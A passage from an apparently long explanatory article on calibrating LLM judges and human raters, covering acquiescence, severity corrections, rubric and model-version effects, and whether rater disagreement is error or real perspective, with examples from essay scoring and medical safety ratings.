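| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the first label correct? | 37% | 63% |
| Do you agree that it is correct? | 37% | 58% |
| Do you disagree that it is correct? | 63% | 43% |

GPT-4o answered "no" more often than expected to the first two questions but less often to the third, where "no" accepts the first label. In all three cases, it rejected the first label more often than when it simply chose between the two, as did the other four models. Braun found extra "no" answers to the third question because the comparison used the number of times a model had originally chosen the second label instead of the first. The five models therefore seem to lean towards rejecting a suggested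 label rather than towards saying "no". Either way, they don't show human acquiescence. All five are now old, though, and Braun tried only one wording of each question.

The survey audits found slight acquiescence instead. In the first audit, 29 of 37 models agreed more than the employees did, and the average difference across all 37 was 0.24 human standard deviations. In the later audit, the median text-generating model agreed less than people did with positively worded statements and more than people did with reversed ones. Answers pulled towards the middle of the scale would produce this pattern without any general tendency to agree.

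Some decision models also seem to have misread negative statements. On a five-point scale, Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86 for "I usually resist new ideas", while the employees averaged 1.86. A developer who asks a judge whether it agrees that an answer is unhelpful could have the same problem. Asking the judge to choose between "helpful" and "unhelpful" avoids the negation.

### Rescaling a judge

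The simplest way to correct for a judge's severity is to shift all its scores by a constant, as Licht and colleagues did for human evaluators. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this correction and two more complex ones on essays that were not used to fit them. The table shows the root-mean-square error, averaged over the judges.

| Correction | Essays with human scores used for fitting | Error on other essays |
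| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 191 points |
| Shift | 10 | 167 points |
| Shift | 100 | 160 points |
| Shift and stretch | 100 | 154 points |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 points |

Ten essays were enough to get most of the benefit of correcting shift. Correcting stretch as well helped a little more, but the difference could be due to chance. Matching the whole distribution did worse, because 100 essays were too few to estimate its shape.

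The remaining error is large, and more rescaling of this kind won't remove it. Rescaling helps if a judge's scores measure the same quality as human scores but on a different scale, not if they measure something else, such as polished vocabulary instead of a sound argument. Unreliable human scores also leave an error that looks the same.

A second human rating helps to separate these explanations. If a rescaled judge agrees with one rater about as well as another person does, there is little evidence that it measures the wrong thing. On the English essays, the best models' scores correlated with one rater's at 0.51 to 0.69, while the second rater's scores correlated with the first's at 0.62 to 0.77. On one of the four sets, the best model agreed with the first rater more closely than the second rater did. The modest correlations on the Brazilian essays may therefore partly reflect noise in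 the human scores.

Even a useful correction may not make a judge good enough for pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, wrongly failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a shift based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still disagreed with the human result on about a quarter of the essays.

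### Changing the rubric or the scale

Developers can also give a judge a more detailed rubric, which might help if it measures the wrong thing, but the essay study shows that changing a rubric can also change a judge's severity. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the models in nearly the same order from lenient to severe (a Kendall's tau of 0.89), while rewording the English one changed the order considerably (0.56). Replacing the five Brazilian criteria with a single overall score changed some models' severity by as much as 0.79 human standard deviations. Developers therefore need to recalibrate a judge after improving its rubric.

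Scoring each criterion in a separate call is a more promising change. In a test of six cheaper models on 125 essays, it reduced the median halo correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. However, it multiplies the number of calls by the number of criteria.

Telling a model to behave more like a person seems less useful. In the first survey audit, neither an instruction to avoid the known biases nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap between models and people.

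If the thresholds are out of order, merging neighbouring answer options may help. *Rating the Raters* suggests that merging one or two options would probably be enough for the questions on insults and status, where only one step was out of order. The questions on violence and genocide need larger changes. Merging loses detail, so it makes sense only where the judge wasn't using the extra options meaningfully. It also doesn't correct severity, because a judge can be just as strict with two options as with five.

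### When the model version changes

A correction fitted to one version of a model may be wrong for the next. The essay study compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair severity changed by more than chance would explain.

| Change of judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
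| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so a developer couldn't have predicted the second change from the first. If a school scored one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, the average would appear to fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Keeping the old correction would preserve this false decline. Fitting a new correction to 100 essays with human scores reduced the average false change to 0.1 points, although a single correction would typically be off by about 7 points.

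To detect such changes, a developer can have both versions score the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change required about 100. The developer has to collect the old version's scores before that version is withdrawn. During the study, the provider withdrew the author's access to Sonnet 4, so Sonnet 4 never scored the English essays.

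Newer versions don't necessarily use the scale more like people do. The later survey audit compared successive releases in ten product lines on an overall measure of how closely the models' answers resembled the employees'. The newest release did worse by more than chance would explain in five lines, and did better by that much in none.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. *Rating the Raters* reversed the order of the hate speech questions, and four of the nine models, the least capable ones, became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers. For the most affected, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half.

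## When does a correction erase a real opinion?

Rescaling a rater's scores can remove differences in how the rater uses the scale, but it can also remove a warning if the rater noticed a problem the others missed. Suppose three people score two medical answers, P and Q, from 1 to 5.

| Rater | P | Q | P, standardized | Q, standardized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | 3 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
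| Second | 4 | 3 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 3.00 | 3.67 | 0.24 | −0.24 |

Q has the higher raw mean, but P has the higher mean after z-score standardization. With only two scores per rater, standardization keeps only their order, so P wins because two of the three raters scored it higher. This result is right if the third rater slightly prefers Q and uses the ends of the scale out of habit, but wrong if she is a nurse who saw a dangerous error in P. The six scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can determine which is true.

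Some corrections would preserve her warning. Subtracting each rater's mean removes differences in severity but leaves Q's 0.67-point lead unchanged, because all three raters scored both answers. Q loses its lead if the correction equalizes how widely the raters spread their scores, or if the raters only say which answer is better.

Using a longer record of each person's scores can also change the result. Suppose each rater's standard deviation comes from their whole history, and the first two raters have equal standard deviations. P then wins only if the third rater's standard deviation is more than twice as large. A 1 therefore counts for more from someone who usually gives 3s and 4s than from someone who often uses the endpoints. But a nurse who mostly reviews risky answers could also have a history full of 1s and 5s.

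### Evidence beyond the scores

A developer could give all three raters the same anchor answers, some ordinary and some with a planted medical error. A rater who favors the ends of the scale will use them for the ordinary answers too. A nurse should score the ordinary answers much as the others do, but differ on the ones with planted errors. Anchoring normally requires all raters to see the same quality in an anchor, but here the developer wants to find differences in what they see.

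Asking the third rater to score P again a month later would help show whether her 1 was a slip, but not whether it came from habit or conviction. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a library of research on language processing, checked whether annotators agreed with their own earlier judgments.

Written reasons are more useful because someone else can check them. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. In a second round, they judged whether the labels and explanations were valid. Two different labels for the same pair can both be valid if the sentence is ambiguous, but a label without a valid reason is probably a mistake.

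An expert could also read P. That should settle whether a dose is wrong, but experts can disagree about standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers about mental health. One criterion was how clearly the AI stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 answers (92%) a 2 on this criterion, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had given a 4.

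In an interview, the psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Few answers included one, so the scores alone look like those of a rater who gives the same number whatever the answer. The psychiatrist's colleague thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The two psychiatrists' averages differed by 1.7 points. A severity correction would have closed that gap, but it would also have hidden that nearly every answer failed a standard that one expert could defend.

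### Scores on cases of known severity

The remaining option is to check whether a rater's low or high scores fall on the right cases. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) develops measures for this and tries them on two public datasets.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes the first dataset, DIVE. It contains 31,980 responses from 637 people in 30 groups, each a combination of age, gender and ethnicity. They rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts, on a five-point scale that Mishra and colleagues number from 0 to 4. Each image had 20 to 30 raters. Five people trained in safety guidelines had also labelled each image safe or unsafe. The second dataset contains 107,620 online comments that people rated for toxicity, also from 0 to 4.

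One of the measures, which I'll call "ordering" in the table below, is based on the share of unsafe images among those with each score. If a rater's scores track severity, the share should rise from 0 to 4. The other measure, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one:

$$D = \sum_s P(\text{score} < s \mid \text{safe}) \times P(\text{score} = s \mid \text{unsafe})$$

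A tie earns no credit, so a rater who gives every image the same score gets zero.

These measures can show whether an extreme score is informative. Suppose 20 of 100 medical answers contain a dangerous error, but most raters notice only five of these errors. The table compares three raters who use only the best and worst scores.

| Rater | Answers given the worst score | Dangerous answers among them | Agreement with the majority | Discrimination |
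| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | 20 | 18 | 85% | 0.88 |
| Picks endpoints at random | 20 | 4 | 77% | 0.16 |
| Never objects | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

Ranking raters by agreement with the majority puts the person who never objects first, because the majority also misses most of the errors. The nurse comes out far ahead if raters are ranked by discrimination, meaning how well their scores separate good answers from bad ones, because she gives her worst scores to dangerous answers.

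The ordering measure is less suitable for her because it gives higher scores to people who use the whole scale. Under the published code, someone who uses only the endpoints can score at most 0.17 out of 1, even with perfect judgment. A developer who wants to know whether a rating of 1 indicates a dangerous answer should therefore look at discrimination and at the share of dangerous answers among the 1s.

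Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to groups, using each group's most common score for each image. The table lists ordering first and discrimination second, both measured against the trained raters' labels.

| Group | Sexual content | Violence | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0.45 / 0.64 | 0.31 / 0.54 | 0.21 / 0.51 |
| Black | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.26 / 0.51 | 0.21 / 0.48 |
| South Asian | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.52 |
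| East Asian | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.19 / 0.51 |
| Latinx | 0.34 / 0.62 | 0.29 / 0.55 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

The groups differed little in discrimination. The largest gap in ordering was for sexual content, where Latinx raters scored lowest. Mishra and colleagues describe Latinx and Black raters as the most responsive to bias, but on the combined measure Black raters scored only 0.002 higher than White raters, well within the margin of error.

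In the analysis of smaller groups that combine age, gender and ethnicity, Latinx and East Asian groups had the weakest ordering. When the reference was instead the other crowd raters' scores, Black groups came last on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd may overlook harms that historically marginalised groups notice and that the guidelines cover. Screening raters by their agreement with the crowd could therefore remove people whose judgments follow the guidelines reasonably well.

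In the toxicity data, where the crowd was also the reference, ordering was weaker among people who considered religion important and among LGBTQ+ raters. Groups aged 18 to 24 did best overall, perhaps because they knew the slang.

The trained raters' labels are also an imperfect standard. Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images on which earlier judgments were split. Each person also rated only about 50 images, which is little evidence for judging an individual. Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups and recommend reading the cases behind a difference. For training based on guidelines, they suggest choosing the most responsive raters from every group. That keeps every group represented but favours the members who agree with the guidelines.

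### Error or perspective?

Some researchers want to remove differences in scale use, while others want to keep the variation between raters. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* treats response styles as a nuisance and part of the error in a score. *Competing for the same value segments?*, a study of Dutch politics, gives the basic argument for correcting scores, which is that people with the same values can use different parts of a scale. In research on data labelling, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman treat disagreement mainly as noise, according to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025).

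Repeated ratings offer some support for this side. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored 250 of the texts. In the first round, the correlation between any two annotators' scores was between −0.24 and 0.24. In the second, the two annotators' scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. If the first disagreements had reflected settled perspectives, the two should have agreed more with themselves than with each other. However, they may have developed a shared understanding of the task between rounds.

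The weakness of the error view is that a correction can mistake a rater's opinion for response style. *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models* examines this risk in tree-shaped item-response models.

On the other side, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Aroyo and Welty, who argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that it persists as researchers collect more ratings. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further, arguing that legitimate variation is worth preserving for its own sake because it reflects the diversity of human values. They want developers to recruit raters who represent the target population and to release each person's judgments.

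Their best evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which found that annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out cases where everyone declared a tie or had only a slight preference. When the researchers examined disagreements by hand, they found that answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in 14% and 24%. A reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores predicted almost as large a gap between two answers when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The average predicted gap was 1.57 points when they agreed and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and some the other.

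But keeping every judgment also keeps the mistakes, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes and real opinions are hard to tell apart in practice. If P contains a dangerous dose, a medical chatbot should not learn from the two 4s. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends deciding how to treat disagreement according to the task, which makes sense here because people can reasonably differ about an answer's tone but not about whether a dose is lethal.

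Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, propose a compromise. Their model estimates one correct label for each group of annotators and treats departures from that label as noise. They tested it on 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct label for everyone. However, the simulation matched the new model's assumption that everyone in a group shares the same view, and real groups are less uniform. In DIVE, the largest ethnic difference was a 0.57 probability that a Black rater would give a higher harm score than a White rater. The model could also treat a real opinion as noise if the rater has no group that shares it, such as a single nurse among lay raters.

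The two sides are partly discussing different things. In HelpSteer2, each annotator scored both answers, so differences in how severely they score or how widely they spread their scores can't explain why two annotators preferred different answers. A developer can correct for severity and still keep such disagreements. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates a rater's general strictness from their reactions to particular items. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) similarly distinguishes between how readily people choose several emotions for a text and which emotions they tend to merge.

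This separation preserves the nurse's objection to one answer but not the psychiatrist's objections to nearly all of them, because a standard that applies to every answer looks the same as severity.

### Comparing the corrections

| Correction | Distortion removed | Data needed | Main assumption | Opinion at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced assignment | Unequal severity between systems' raters | Control over who scores what | Raters treat all systems alike | A rare expert's objection, which the average dilutes |
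| Comparisons | Severity and most differences in stretch | One person's judgment of both answers | The order is enough | How serious an objection is, and whether both answers are bad |
| Anchors | Severity, and stretch if there are several anchors | Every rater's scores for shared or linked answers | Everyone sees the same quality in an anchor | Specialist knowledge that affects anchor scores |
| Standardization | Severity and stretch | Many scores per rater on similar work | Raters' real opinions have the same average and spread | General strictness and strong convictions |
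| Shrinkage | Overcorrection based on few scores | Several scores per rater and a measure of quality | Raters vary around a common average | Unusual views from people with few ratings |
| Rasch model | Severity and the difficulty of criteria | A connected network of raters and answers | All raters judge one shared kind of quality | Views that vary by topic, which appear as poor fit |
| Weighting for self-selection | Unequal chances of giving a rating | Posting rates for each opinion, or a good substitute | Silent users resemble the raters who stand in for them | Opinions that nobody posted |

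Shrinkage usually accompanies another correction, and it can hurt individuals even when it helps on average, as PEBS did for 28% of raters.

For ranking systems, balanced assignment is the best starting point because it changes nobody's scores. Comparisons or standardization can then reduce the influence of raters with a large stretch. But a ranking by preference needs a separate count of serious failures. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored answers from −2 to +2. A score of −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful problem. The most preferred model got such a score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second-place model. The models didn't all face the same cases, so this doesn't prove that the second model was safer.

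In the subset with both kinds of judgment, clinicians rated the answer they chose as no safer than the other in 46% of comparisons, and as less safe in 4%. Most of the 46% were therefore ties, and many ties may have involved two safe answers.

Comparisons made by the same person are usually the best data for training a reward model. In the opening example, however, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the three comparisons would give P a 67% chance of winning, with no sign of danger. Developers therefore need a separate safety signal that can override the vote once someone has confirmed a warning. Elhassan and colleagues adjusted their ranking in a similar way, reversing a clinician's choice if the same clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. That wouldn't help with P, because the two raters who preferred it never noticed the error. Where people differ in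 taste, a reward model can predict a range of scores instead of one number. Zhang and colleagues found that this made it easier to identify the pairs that people disagreed on.

Estimating the share of users harmed requires an absolute standard, so comparisons and standardized scores are unsuitable. An average score isn't enough either. The clinicians gave two models average harmlessness scores of 0.92 and 0.93, but reported a meaningful problem in 7.2% of their ratings of the first and 14.8% of their ratings of the second. The developer needs a fixed definition of harm and either a random sample of conversations or weights that correct for self-selection.

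A majority vote is also risky here. If only one rater in three can recognise a dangerous error, the majority will miss it. It is safer to have experts check every answer that at least one rater flags. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, and raters flag 160 of those along with 98 safe ones. The raw rate is 2.58%, which falls to 1.60% once experts remove the safe answers. The true rate is 2%, because the raters missed 40 dangerous answers. Finding those would take a lot of checking, since a random sample of 500 unflagged answers would contain only about two. Even a perfect count of dangerous answers wouldn't show how many people were harmed, because some users ignore bad advice. To learn how many followed it, the developer would have to contact them.
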